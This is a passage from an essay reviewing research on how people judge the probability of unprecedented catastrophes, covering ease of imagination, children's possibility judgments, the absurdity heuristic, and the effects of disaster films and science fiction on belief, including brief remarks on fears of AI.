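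The finding has not held up well. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled 582 results from 263 studies that compared short and long lists. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated a correlation of 0.10 or 0.19, depending on the method. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who criticizes his field's use of statistics, reanalyzed their data in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on his blog Replication Index.

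Small studies reach statistical significance only if they happen to show a large effect. If journals mostly print significant results, the smallest published studies will show the largest effects, and a statistician can extend that trend to estimate the effect without sampling error. Schimmack noticed that seven samples of fewer than ten people were distorting the trend. Six of them were parts of a single unpublished experiment on 198 children. When he gave larger samples more weight, the estimate fell to 0.006. He also collected 128 published studies, and 83% of them reported a significant effect. From the spread of their results, he estimated that only 8% of all such tests would produce a significant effect.

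Large repetitions of the assertiveness experiment also showed no significant effect. Yeager and colleagues found none in 2019 with 1,325 people. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) found none with 661 people, and none in three further experiments on how confident eyewitnesses feel. In three of their four studies, people found the longer task harder, but this made no difference to their judgments. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* reports a similar result from two preregistered experiments with 392 people, who recalled few or many images before saying how much they liked something.

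Schimmack concludes that there is no credible evidence for the effect, which seems right for judgments of one's own assertiveness. He allows that some variations may have produced real effects, and the stronger results he lists include judgments about things people know little about, such as how expensive a store is. Most people also know little about unprecedented scenarios, so felt ease could matter more there, but this would need a large replication before anyone could rely on it.

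The broader form of availability has better support. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project, repeated the letter-position experiment with about 2,900 people, who again overestimated how often letters come first in words. The result for the invented disease could also hold even if the feeling of ease or difficulty plays no role. A student who tries to picture an inflamed liver has more difficulty but also comes up with less material, and may reasonably notice that they remember nothing similar.

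### Imagining a terror attack or a flood

Newer experiments cast some doubt on whether imagining a danger makes it seem greater. In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) divided 277 participants into four groups. One group imagined sitting in a restaurant on a holiday abroad and hearing explosions and shooting nearby. The second imagined that this had happened on a past holiday, the third thought about terrorism in general terms, and the fourth did no exercise. All four groups rated the risk of future attacks abroad similarly. Bø and Wolff wondered whether terror attacks were already so vivid that imagining another made no difference.

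*I Can See Clearly Now* (2020) examined ease of imagination using climate hazards. In a pilot survey of tourists in Bergen, people who found the consequences of a hazard easier to imagine also thought it more likely, with a correlation of 0.44. In the main experiment, half of 170 students imagined scenes such as a flooded road ahead of their car, and half thought about how the frequency of floods might change. The students who imagined scenes rated their personal risk from floods at 4.75 on a seven-point scale, and those who thought about frequency rated it at 4.89.

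This is weaker evidence against Sherman and colleagues' finding than it looks. The students were asked "How risky is it if you experience more floods", which assumes the floods happen and mostly measures how bad they would be. Bø and Wolff also meant to compare a hazard that is hard to picture (floods) with an easy one (extreme temperatures), but the students found both equally easy to picture. Both experiments were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

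In the flood experiment, students who found their imagined events realistic also saw more risk, with correlations of about 0.3. How easy they had found the task was only weakly related to the risk they saw (0.01 to 0.18). Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) describe a theory that would explain this. In this theory, picturing an event leads people to believe it may happen in their future only if it also fits what they know and expect of their own lives. That fit is close to plausibility as Connell and Keane describe it.

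### What ease of imagination is evidence of

In *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the ease of imagining a scenario is evidence of its probability, and whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. He was responding to the writer Will Wilkinson, who had objected to a political forecast that rested on the phrase "easy to imagine". Wilkinson pointed out that it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War.

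How well ease of imagination indicates probability depends on where the images come from. A commuter who easily pictures a traffic jam on Monday is drawing on hundreds of Mondays, so the ease reflects how often jams happen. This may partly explain the Bergen correlation, since people who have lived through floods can picture them and have some reason to expect more. The students who imagined headaches were also drawing on experience, but of other illnesses, which gave them no information about how fast the invented one was spreading. Fiction is an even worse source, because writers choose events for interest rather than frequency. One of Hanson's readers suggested that people should never be more confident in an easily imagined scenario than they are that its source is unbiased.

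People can easily imagine what would follow even from something that will never happen. Byrne (2023), in *How people think about the truth of hypothetical impossibilities*, found that people accept that if humans were made of steel, they would not bruise easily. They know that steel is hard, so the conclusion is obvious. This ease comes from the link between the premise and the conclusion, and has no bearing on whether the premise will come true.

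Imagining may still help people use accurate information they get elsewhere. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study by Sinclair and colleagues, which found that pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risk.

The same reader of Hanson's described an inability to imagine something as a failed search. A failed search is stronger evidence that there is nothing to find when the searcher was more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a route to some catastrophe exists, and that a specialist would find an existing route 80% of the time and a newcomer 5% of the time. If the specialist finds nothing, the chance that a route exists falls from 10% to about 2%. If the newcomer finds nothing, it falls only to 9.5%, though the newcomer may feel just as sure as the specialist that they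 can't see how the catastrophe would happen.

Yudkowsky took the argument further in a reply to Hanson, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He argued that anyone who can calculate the lift on a helium balloon should trust the calculation, even though a rising object sounds absurd because most things fall when released. He added that people who dismissed absurd-sounding predictions over the last few centuries did worse than if they had said "I don't know". A commenter objected that the strange things that came true are a self-selected sample, and this seems right. By the Brier score, giving every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance beats giving each 50% if fewer than about a quarter come true. But the commenter agreed that strangeness alone cannot justify a near-zero probability for a prediction about the distant future.

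### When the listener cannot picture the steps

In the 1930s, a family with a new refrigerator could not have pictured its coolant thinning the ozone layer. Chemists did not work out the mechanism until 1974, and most people who later accepted it still could not picture the reactions and relied on scientists who had measurements. When someone cannot imagine the steps of a danger like this, it is largely because they don't know the chemistry, so their difficulty is almost no evidence about whether the danger is real.

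If the result for the invented disease carries over, asking such a listener to "just imagine it" could backfire. The listener would fail to picture the catastrophe and would then judge it less likely than if the speaker had only described it. Neither Sherman and colleagues nor Bø and Wolff tested this directly. The invented disease had symptoms that were hard to picture, but it was an ordinary kind of event, and the floods turned out to be easy to imagine.

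A direct test would describe the same catastrophe to everyone, spell out the steps for only half of them, and ask some people in each half to imagine it before estimating its probability. Those who read the steps might give a higher estimate because they had learned something, so the effect of imagining would again have to be measured among people who had read the same text.

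## Pet peacocks and walking through walls: how people decide that something is impossible

People who struggle to picture an event may think it less likely. Young children often go further and call an event impossible, even when they can picture it. Psychologists have spent almost twenty years trying to explain this. Some of their explanations also apply to adults, who have to judge events unlike any they have seen.

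### What young children call impossible

In 2007 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked adults and children aged 4 to 8 whether various things could happen in real life. Some were ordinary, such as eating an apple, some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall, and some were odd but possible, such as keeping a lion as a pet or drinking onion juice. Children of every age agreed with adults about the ordinary and impossible events. But four-year-olds called the odd events impossible nearly as often as the impossible ones, and six-year-olds called them impossible about half the time. Eight-year-olds still judged the odd events possible less often than adults, who judged them possible about as often as the ordinary ones.

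*Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many experiments that followed. Researchers have found the same pattern in China and Iran, and with photographs, drawings or no pictures. Confusion about chance doesn't fully explain it, because children who see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one generally agree that someone could pull out the red one without looking. Those children can see every possible outcome, but a child who hears about onion juice has to think of how someone could get some, much as people who saw a shortened fault tree had to think of the missing branches.

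Young children also often say that nobody could wear pajamas to school or lie to a parent. They have probably told lies themselves, so perhaps they hear "could" as "is allowed to". Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, tested this with 159 children aged 4 to 7. They asked some children whether someone could do various things in real life, and others whether anyone had ever done them. Four were improbable: having a pet peacock, painting polka dots on a plane, growing a beard down to the ground and eating pickle-flavored ice cream. Four were wrong, such as cheating in a game, and four were ordinary.

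If children had only been hearing "could" as "is allowed to", they should have agreed that people have done the improbable things, but most did not. They said yes to the improbable events 29–42% of the time when asked "could someone" and 15–28% of the time when asked "has someone ever" (95% confidence intervals). For the immoral events, children under five mostly said no and those above about six mostly said yes, and the choice of question made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, 61 children aged 5 to 7 were told that somebody claimed to have done each thing and were asked whether the claim could be true. They said yes to 89–97% of the ordinary claims, 46–64% of the immoral ones and 11–24% of the improbable ones.

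Pabla and colleagues conclude that children mean what they say, and the results support this fairly well. But each child answered only one kind of question, so individual children might answer the three kinds differently. As groups, the children did distinguish slightly between what could happen and what had happened. They were more willing to say that someone could have a pet peacock than that anyone ever had.

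Anyone who treats "could this happen?" as the same question as "has this ever happened?" will reject every unprecedented scenario, including any that are possible. The experiments can't show whether children would make this mistake, because all four of the improbable events have happened.

### How they might decide

Shtulman and Carey proposed that children try to think of circumstances that would bring an event about, and call the event impossible if they find none. This is close to the simulation heuristic. But children who do think of a way often call the event impossible anyway. When researchers asked six- and seven-year-olds to explain how someone could have got a pet peacock or a unicorn, some suggested a pet store. The same children overwhelmingly denied that these things could happen in real life, although they may have been explaining how the events would happen in a story. In another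 study, children aged 6 to 8 had some success picturing a person making onion juice, but often denied that this was possible.

Learning how something works does not help much by itself either. In one experiment described by Goulding and colleagues, children heard that a juicer squeezes the liquid out of whatever goes in, so that apples give apple juice. This did not make them more willing to accept that a person could drink cauliflower juice. Children who heard the same explanation with pickle juice as the example were more willing, apparently because they had a precedent in another strange juice. The explanation also helped, since children who learned both it and the precedent accepted more than children who learned only the precedent.

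A precedent can make a similar event seem more plausible even without explaining how it could happen. Children are more likely to accept that someone could have a pet zebra after hearing about a pet elephant. *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events* reports an experiment in which 120 children aged 4 to 6 heard either ordinary or improbable facts that contained no causal information. Those who heard the improbable facts were more likely to accept similar improbable events.

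Adults seem to use precedents too. Most people agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200, though few know any biology that would rule out 200. Goulding and colleagues suggest that people compare each age with the oldest they have heard of. *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* found a related pattern across seven studies with 6,405 people, who thought it more plausible that past events could have gone differently when the imagined world seemed more similar to the real one.

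If this is how people judge new hazards, their judgments depend heavily on which past event they choose for comparison. Forecasters have the same problem when they pick a reference class for a base rate, though they at least have to name the class.

Children can use a precedent to judge what is possible, but this does not show that they normally search their memory for one. Precedent also does not explain why children say that people cannot lie, since they know of plenty of lies. Some researchers therefore suspect that young children do not yet distinguish what can happen from what should happen. If so, we would expect children to reject immoral events more firmly than odd ones, but they do the opposite.

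Goulding and colleagues think several of these processes work together. In their account, children start by calling anything unexpected impossible, knowledge of similar events makes them less strict, and thinking about causes can change their minds when something prompts them to reflect. This is a sensible reading of mixed evidence, but an account with so many parts would be hard to disprove.

Older children and adults may also ask whether anything would prevent an event. Young children often explain why something is impossible by just repeating that it is, whereas adults tend to name a fact or a law that rules it out. This suggests that adults accept an event unless they can think of an obstacle. Byrne found a similar tolerance in her experiments on impossible premises, where participants sometimes accepted both that Plato would have a small nose if he were identical to Socrates and that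 he would not have one, presumably because they knew nothing about either man's nose.

Two people who know equally little about a hazard could therefore reach opposite conclusions. One might call it impossible after finding no way it could happen, while the other calls it possible after finding nothing that would stop it. Both searches were likely to fail whether or not the hazard is possible, so neither result is much evidence.

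### Adults in a hurry

Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, compared people's first reactions with their considered judgments in three studies. Adults normally agree that immoral actions are possible, but they were more likely to call them impossible when they had to answer quickly. Time pressure did not have this effect for ordinary or improbable events. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the finding in a registered report, a type of study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data.

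The wording of the question may account for part of the effect. A 2022 study found that adults called immoral actions impossible more than a quarter of the time, even when researchers asked them to think it over. As Pabla and colleagues point out, some of those adults probably thought the question was about what is acceptable. Researchers could test this by asking hurried adults whether anyone has ever done such a thing, but Pabla and colleagues leave open how those adults would answer.

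Phillips defends the first reaction as a useful shortcut. Someone with a problem could do infinitely many things, and the immoral ones are rarely good solutions, so ignoring them saves effort (TheScienceBreaker, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*). In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed wider research and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable.

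The experiments concern what a person might do, whereas a catastrophe is something that happens to people, so they do not show that hurried people will call catastrophes impossible because catastrophes are bad. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that people apply the moral filter to their own actions and to those of people close to them. He thinks they judge what strangers might do in another way, since it would be dangerous never to expect anything bad. The filter might still matter for a disaster that somebody would have to cause on purpose, such as the release of an engineered virus, because a hurried listener may feel that nobody would do that. These studies did not test such a case.

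These experiments differ more broadly from judgments of catastrophe. Most adults already accept that a nuclear war could happen but disagree about how likely it is, which a yes-or-no question can't measure. The events in the experiments are also small and mostly harmless. A peacock in the garden affects one household, so children's answers about it don't show whether the size of a disaster makes people less willing to believe in it.

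### Fitting an event to what one knows

People find some impossible events more impossible than others. Most rate making a frog vanish as harder magic than making it double in size. People seem to judge how far an event lies from normal experience even when they don't believe it could happen, which makes this judgment look more like a degree of plausibility than a simple yes or no.

Connell and Keane's model allows for such degrees, since a listener's knowledge can support a scenario more or less strongly. Klein and colleagues explain that the model also separates understanding a scenario from assessing it. Familiar wording mainly helps people understand a scenario faster, while a good fit between the events helps them both understand and assess it. Replacing technical terms with everyday words may therefore make a scenario easier to follow without making it seem more likely.

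In Klein and colleagues' model, people usually start to check a story after they come to doubt their current explanation, and then they extend that explanation or look for a new one. The 23 cases they studied were real situations, in which new facts can expose a bad explanation. Someone who has wrongly dismissed a future catastrophe may meet no such fact until the catastrophe happens. Even if warning signs appear, people who notice them may not report them. The organizational theorist Karl Weick, whom Klein and colleagues quote, observed that people hesitate to report an event that seems so implausible that others might not believe them.

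Readers can also discard implausible statements quickly. In *Explaining away the impossible*, Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026) had adults read German sentences and judge how plausible each was. Some were nonsense, such as one about a man who wrote down his thoughts every evening in his bike. Others had an unexpected but sensible ending, such as one about a man who liked to cycle to work in the rain. Participants read the nonsense faster and were worse at recognizing its words later. The researchers suggest that people who knew to expect nonsense dismissed it as uninformative.

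An earlier experiment that did not ask for these judgments found the reverse, so the result probably depends on the task. Seeing the impossible thing happen also makes a difference. WBHM's *Impossible, you say?* describes toddlers who got a toy called a "blick" from a machine that seemed to contain none. They stared in surprise and usually remembered the toy's name. People who hear about an unprecedented catastrophe have only a description, which they can easily stop listening to.

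### The absurdity heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of dismissal the absurdity heuristic and describes it as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge probability by resemblance. People think Linda is likely to be a feminist because she resembles one, and they think an egg is very unlikely to unscramble itself because that is nothing like what eggs usually do.

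Yudkowsky suspects that people react more strongly to an absurd claim when it is part of a plan or a possible swindle. Someone who says he saw a little blue man on the street is merely odd, but you have a reason to be angry if he says the little blue man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for your wallet. This might explain why people are so hostile to forecasts about technology, since the forecaster often wants money or a change of policy.

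As Yudkowsky says, citing Hanson, a heuristic is not necessarily a bias. He describes three situations in which the feeling of absurdity misleads people, and these situations need different remedies.

Sometimes people trust their feeling that something is impossible even when they know the relevant physical laws or could ask someone who does. In 1913 the American radio inventor Lee de Forest faced fraud charges for selling shares on the promise that radio would soon carry speech across the Atlantic. His accusers called his statements absurd. Two years later, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

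Sometimes statistical evidence conflicts with a simple rule. Yudkowsky's example is research which, he says, found that extra spending on medicine does not improve health. People reject this finding on the grounds that medicine cures diseases. Readers may doubt his account of the research, but that is a poor reason to reject the finding, because medicine can cure diseases even if extra treatment does not help people who already have doctors.

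Sometimes the familiar patterns do not last. Yudkowsky argues that everyday life looks so different after fifty years that a forecast gains little from fitting today's patterns. Deeper laws are more stable. He claims that no surprise of the 20th century violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. So even a well-tested law can need revision, though far less often than our sense of what looks normal changes.

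Checking claims against the laws of physics would have given the right answer in several famous cases. Goulding and colleagues list people who confidently ruled out transatlantic radio, flying machines and nuclear energy, none of which broke a law of physics. They also mention inventors who worked on perpetual motion machines, which do break one. Expertise does not guarantee a correct judgment, since Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power despite knowing more about the atom than almost anyone. Most listeners do not know the physics, so they can judge a claim only by whether it feels impossible.

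### "Absurd" as a bet

People use "absurd" both for the feeling that a claim is strange and for the verdict that it is almost certainly false. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the verdict is a very strong bet. Suppose a person calls ten claims absurd, meaning that each has a 1% chance of being true, and one turns out to be true. A second person gives each claim a 10% chance. The first person does slightly better on each of the nine false claims, having given the correct answer 99% rather than 90%. On the true claim, the first person gave the correct answer only 1%, while the second gave it 10%.

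One way to compare them is to multiply the probabilities each person gave to what actually happened, treating the claims as independent. A higher product is better. The table adds a third person, who uses "absurd" to mean 0.1%, and a second case in which only one claim in 200 is true.

| Probability given to every claim | One of 10 claims is true | One of 200 claims is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
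| 1% | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 3.9% | Less than one in 10 billion |

If one of ten claims is true, a person who gives each claim a 10% chance has a product about four times as high as a person who gives each 1%. Their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.090 and 0.098. The Brier score limits the penalty for any single mistake, while a person who gives 0% to something that happens has a product of zero, however good their other forecasts were. The product is more useful for rare disasters because it penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

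But when only one claim in 200 is true, 1% is the best of the three answers and 10% is a very bad one. The two answers do equally well when about 4% of the claims are true. So the commenter's argument works only if people are wrong fairly often when they call things absurd. Checking this would require a list of absurd-sounding predictions compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. Another commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which came true or nearly so, but it included only predictions that somebody at the time thought worth making.

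### What quick dismissal saves

The best argument for the heuristic is that it saves time. In the invented example of 1,000 alarming scenarios, 945 sounded absurd and 5 of those were real. If a proper examination took one person a week, examining all 945 would take about 20 working years, and people can invent new bizarre claims much faster than anyone can examine them. A person known for examining every claim would also attract swindlers. One of Yudkowsky's commenters quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown, which means that being laughed at does not show an idea is right.

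The calculation is different for an institution. A thousand analysts could examine the 945 scenarios in about a week, and finding five real catastrophes would easily justify the work. A citizen can therefore reasonably ignore a strange warning that a government should investigate.

Scott Alexander makes a more philosophical defense of judging ideas by how absurd they seem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader asked how he could mock Neom but take seriously other ideas that many people find absurd, such as AI risk. Alexander replied that every argument eventually rests on an assumption that seems silly to doubt. He could calculate that Neom would cost ten times its budget, but the calculation would assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone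 else. He could check their past projects, but that would assume they aren't hiding a revolutionary building method.

This shows that people have to stop questioning somewhere, but it doesn't show where they should stop. Alexander admits this, noting that a man who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans has also stopped somewhere. When writing for others, Alexander would stop at the first point his readers accept. By that standard, it is fine to laugh at Neom if nobody in the audience believes in it. When he was young, some skeptics answered a book of experiments on telepathy by calling its readers morons, which fails the standard because those readers had come looking for arguments.

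For private thinking, he offers what he calls parts of a "mediocre answer". One is to track how your predictions turn out. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing too much. Another is to occasionally pick something you feel sure about and investigate it thoroughly. Such spot checks are good at exposing a very unreliable sense of absurdity. If a third of the claims someone dismisses were true, checking five at random would turn up at least one true claim 87% of the time. Spot checks are much worse at finding rare exceptions. Checking 50 of the 945 absurd-sounding scenarios at random would find at least one of the five real dangers only about a quarter of the time.

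Alexander also recommends asking how a claim came to your attention. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea. Neom deserved some thought because the Saudi government was backing it with $500 billion, so anyone who called it absurd had to explain why a government would waste so much money. Alexander's explanation was a megalomaniac king and advisers too frightened to object. He was uneasy about this explanation because arguments about motives are easy to make against anyone.

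His question is still more useful to most listeners than asking whether a scenario sounds absurd. In 1974, someone who couldn't follow the chemistry of the ozone layer could find out that the warning came from chemists who had worked out the reactions, and that other chemists were able to check them.

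## Films about nuclear war, climate and robots: what resemblance to fiction does to belief

Scott Alexander's advice to ask how a claim came to your attention is awkward to apply to dangers that most people first encountered in a film. Audiences had watched machines turn on their makers long before they heard an expert discuss the possibility. Some commentators say that fiction inflates people's fears by making such a danger feel real. Others say that people find a real danger easy to dismiss once it looks like a film plot. Two disaster films, one about nuclear war and one about climate change, gave researchers a chance to check both claims.

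### A televised nuclear war

In November 1983 more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. Views on nuclear war and defense hardly changed. Unexpectedly, the film helped President Reagan, apparently because frightened viewers rallied behind him.

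Interviewing everyone on a single evening leaves little time for other news to change people's minds, but it can miss slower effects. Dozens of other researchers studied the film's effects over periods from minutes to months, and Fiske (1986) reviewed their results in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast, though this faded after several weeks. They also became more pessimistic about food, medical care, their own survival and the chances of rebuilding the country. According to Fiske, the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought a nuclear war was, or on which policies they favored.

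In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. Estimates of the probability of nuclear war were among the responses that changed. But many of the changes were just as true of people who had skipped the film as of those who had watched it, and Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed to the impact. The film's own effect is hard to isolate because people who have heard about a film for weeks are not a clean comparison group.

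The broadcast probably raised the perceived probability of nuclear war only slightly or briefly, if at all. Powell notes in a master's thesis on the period that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, and that war seemed no more imminent to them after the broadcast than before.

The pattern fits what the film showed. Before 1983, people interviewed about nuclear war mostly described it in general terms, such as "utter destruction", and the film gave them specific scenes. It concentrated on what happens after the missiles land, and viewers' beliefs about that aftermath were the ones that changed. It told them little about whether the superpowers would start a war. Fiske describes a similar result from 1970, when researchers showed people a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It made them more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy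 views.

### A sudden ice age

*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, was about a less familiar danger. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic, a giant wave hits Manhattan and a new ice age begins within days. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz recall in *Double Impact* (2004) that environmental activists hoped the film would win support for their cause, while many climate scientists feared it would trivialize the subject.

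Reusswig and colleagues questioned 1,118 people at cinemas in six German cities just before and just after they saw the film. They expected viewers to think climate change more probable after seeing it. About four weeks later they reached some of the same people by telephone, and 99 of them answered the question about probability all three times.

| Climate change is... | All viewers, before | All viewers, after | Follow-up group, before | Follow-up group, after | Follow-up group, four weeks later |
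|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% | 48 people | 30 | 33 |
| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% | 44 | 62 | 54 |
| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Most viewers still thought climate change probable, but they were less sure of it. 247 people left the top answer, "very probable", and only 69 joined it. Some people change their answers at random when asked twice, and those who start at the top can only move down, but random changes should move roughly as many people into the top answer as out of it. The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness, because people may answer a second questionnaire more cautiously whatever they have watched in between.

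If the film did cause the drop, viewers' answers about its realism give only limited support to the obvious explanation, that they thought the film was nonsense and so doubted climate change too. About 10% of viewers called the film pure fiction, 79% said it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, and 11% said it simply showed what climate science had found. A third of those who called it pure fiction also thought climate change improbable, compared with 9% of the other viewers. But only 107 viewers called it pure fiction, and 18 of them still thought climate change very probable. Even if the other 89 had all thought it very probable before the film, they would account for only half of the net fall.

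Reusswig and colleagues suggest instead that the film conflicted with what viewers already believed. Viewers expected slow warming, mostly in the distant future and in other countries, but the film showed a sudden freeze in New York. They may have reasoned that if this was climate change, they were less sure it would happen. The researchers admit that this explanation is speculative, but it agrees with Connell and Keane's account of plausibility, in which a scenario seems less plausible when it conflicts with what a person knows.

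The German viewers became less sure of climate change but did not see it as less dangerous. About 56% called it extremely dangerous to humanity both before and after the film. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 301 viewers in Norwich, England, before and after the film. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, although 61% of viewers did not change their answer. Viewers also became slightly less likely to expect climate change in their own lifetime, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Only 5% of the Norwich viewers had come because they were interested in environmental films, while 36% of the German audience cited an interest in climate, so the drop in belief is unlikely to be limited to climate enthusiasts.

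The results from the United States look more favorable to the film. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) describes two national surveys by Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change. He ran one a week before the release and the other four weeks later, and sought out extra viewers for the second. His later essay, *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who had not seen the film. Viewers were also more convinced that global warming was real, and more likely to expect extreme weather, a shutdown of the Gulf Stream or a new ice age.

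Those comparisons are between people who chose to see the film and people who didn't. Big Think points out that audiences for films with a message tend to agree with it beforehand. Leiserowitz adjusted for political and demographic differences, but two people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate. About a tenth of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point. Leiserowitz nevertheless concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale".

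The German and British researchers avoided this problem by questioning the same people before and after the film, but neither team had a comparison group who did not see it. Because each method has a different flaw, the disagreement over belief is hard to resolve. The German and American results agree more closely on what people pictured. In Germany, the share of viewers who named cold spells among the most dangerous effects of climate change rose by 20 percentage points, and the share who named rising seas went from 37% to 48%. Viewers saw heat and drought, which the film left out, as less dangerous afterwards.

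Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports that researchers from Cambridge questioned some cinemagoers before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more on cutting greenhouse gases but understood the science less well than those who had not.

### How people absorb claims from stories

People learn from fiction even when they know it is fiction. In a 2003 study by Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger, people read short stories that made claims about the world, some of them false, and later took a general knowledge test. Those who had read a false claim were more likely to give it as their answer, and they often believed they had known it before the experiment.

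Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis suggested in 1997 that readers accept such claims by default and reject them only when something prompts them to check. In their experiment, students at Yale and Princeton read a story in which characters made dubious claims. Students came to agree with the claims more when the story was set at the other university, but not when it was set at their own. The researchers proposed that a familiar setting makes people read more critically. When other psychologists repeated the study, stories again changed readers' beliefs, but the difference between settings did not reappear.

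How absorbed a person becomes in a story also influences belief. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) called this absorption "transportation", meaning that the story takes up a reader's attention, feelings and mental images. They gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were more inclined to think that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and they noticed fewer passages that rang false. Telling readers that the story was fact or fiction made no reliable difference. However, absorption depended mostly on the reader, and people who already fear psychiatric patients may find such a story more gripping. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) likewise argues that fiction leaves people less inclined to argue back.

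The claims in these experiments were mostly asides or unstated morals of the story. A catastrophe in a film is usually the main event, so viewers have more reason to question it. This could explain why the German audience learned about ocean currents from *The Day After Tomorrow* but still became less sure about climate change.

A story can also seem realistic in two senses. It may be consistent with its own rules, as time travel is in a film about time travel, or it may match the real world. Consistency is enough to keep an audience absorbed, but someone who has to estimate a real probability afterwards needs the story to match the real world. One of the eleven people who joined Lowe and colleagues' discussion groups a month later was sure the world could not freeze in a day, and so found the whole film unbelievable. Another complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended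 and Hollywood started", and said the film would have affected him more if he had known. A third thought he would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

These remarks come from very few people, but they suggest that a film can make a true claim less believable by surrounding it with false ones. A viewer who can't tell which claims are true may trust all of them a little less.

### Killer robots

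Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Activists who want a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and the activists' opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in 2018 on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results on the political science site Good Authority.

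In "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter varied whether a survey called autonomous weapons "killer robots". They also asked all respondents which popular films and series they had seen, including several with murderous machines. Half answered these questions before the ones about weapons, as a reminder of science fiction, and half answered them after. Neither the label nor the reminder significantly affected opposition to the weapons. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots".

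People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, especially if they had just answered questions about films. Their greater opposition does not show that films caused it, because science fiction fans differ from other people in many ways. The effect of the film questions is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to answer them before or after giving their views on the weapons. However, this effect applies only to the most devoted fans, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance.

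Young and Carpenter conclude that the public fears the weapons themselves and not the label. Few people mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their views, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. That is reasonable evidence against a large effect. But a survey with 500 people in each half is likely to detect a difference in a yes-or-no answer only if it is about nine percentage points or more. The label could also have frightened some people and made others dismissive, and these reactions would offset each other in the average.

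Other studies suggest that fiction does not push opinion in just one direction. In a national survey on human gene editing, Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues (*Fictional scenarios, real concerns*) found that attention to science fiction was associated with perceiving both risks and benefits. The three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* showed that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Reading about a tyranny seems to affect what people think is justified in response to one, which is a separate matter from how probable they think it is.

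### The argument over AI

Several writers hold that films have taught people to fear AI. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wondered whether anyone would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity (quoted in ICDS, 2018). In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) extends the argument to researchers, saying that generations of engineers grew up on science fiction, which can make certain ideas seem established whether or not they are sound. He regards science fiction as popular drama that may supply metaphors but not forecasts.

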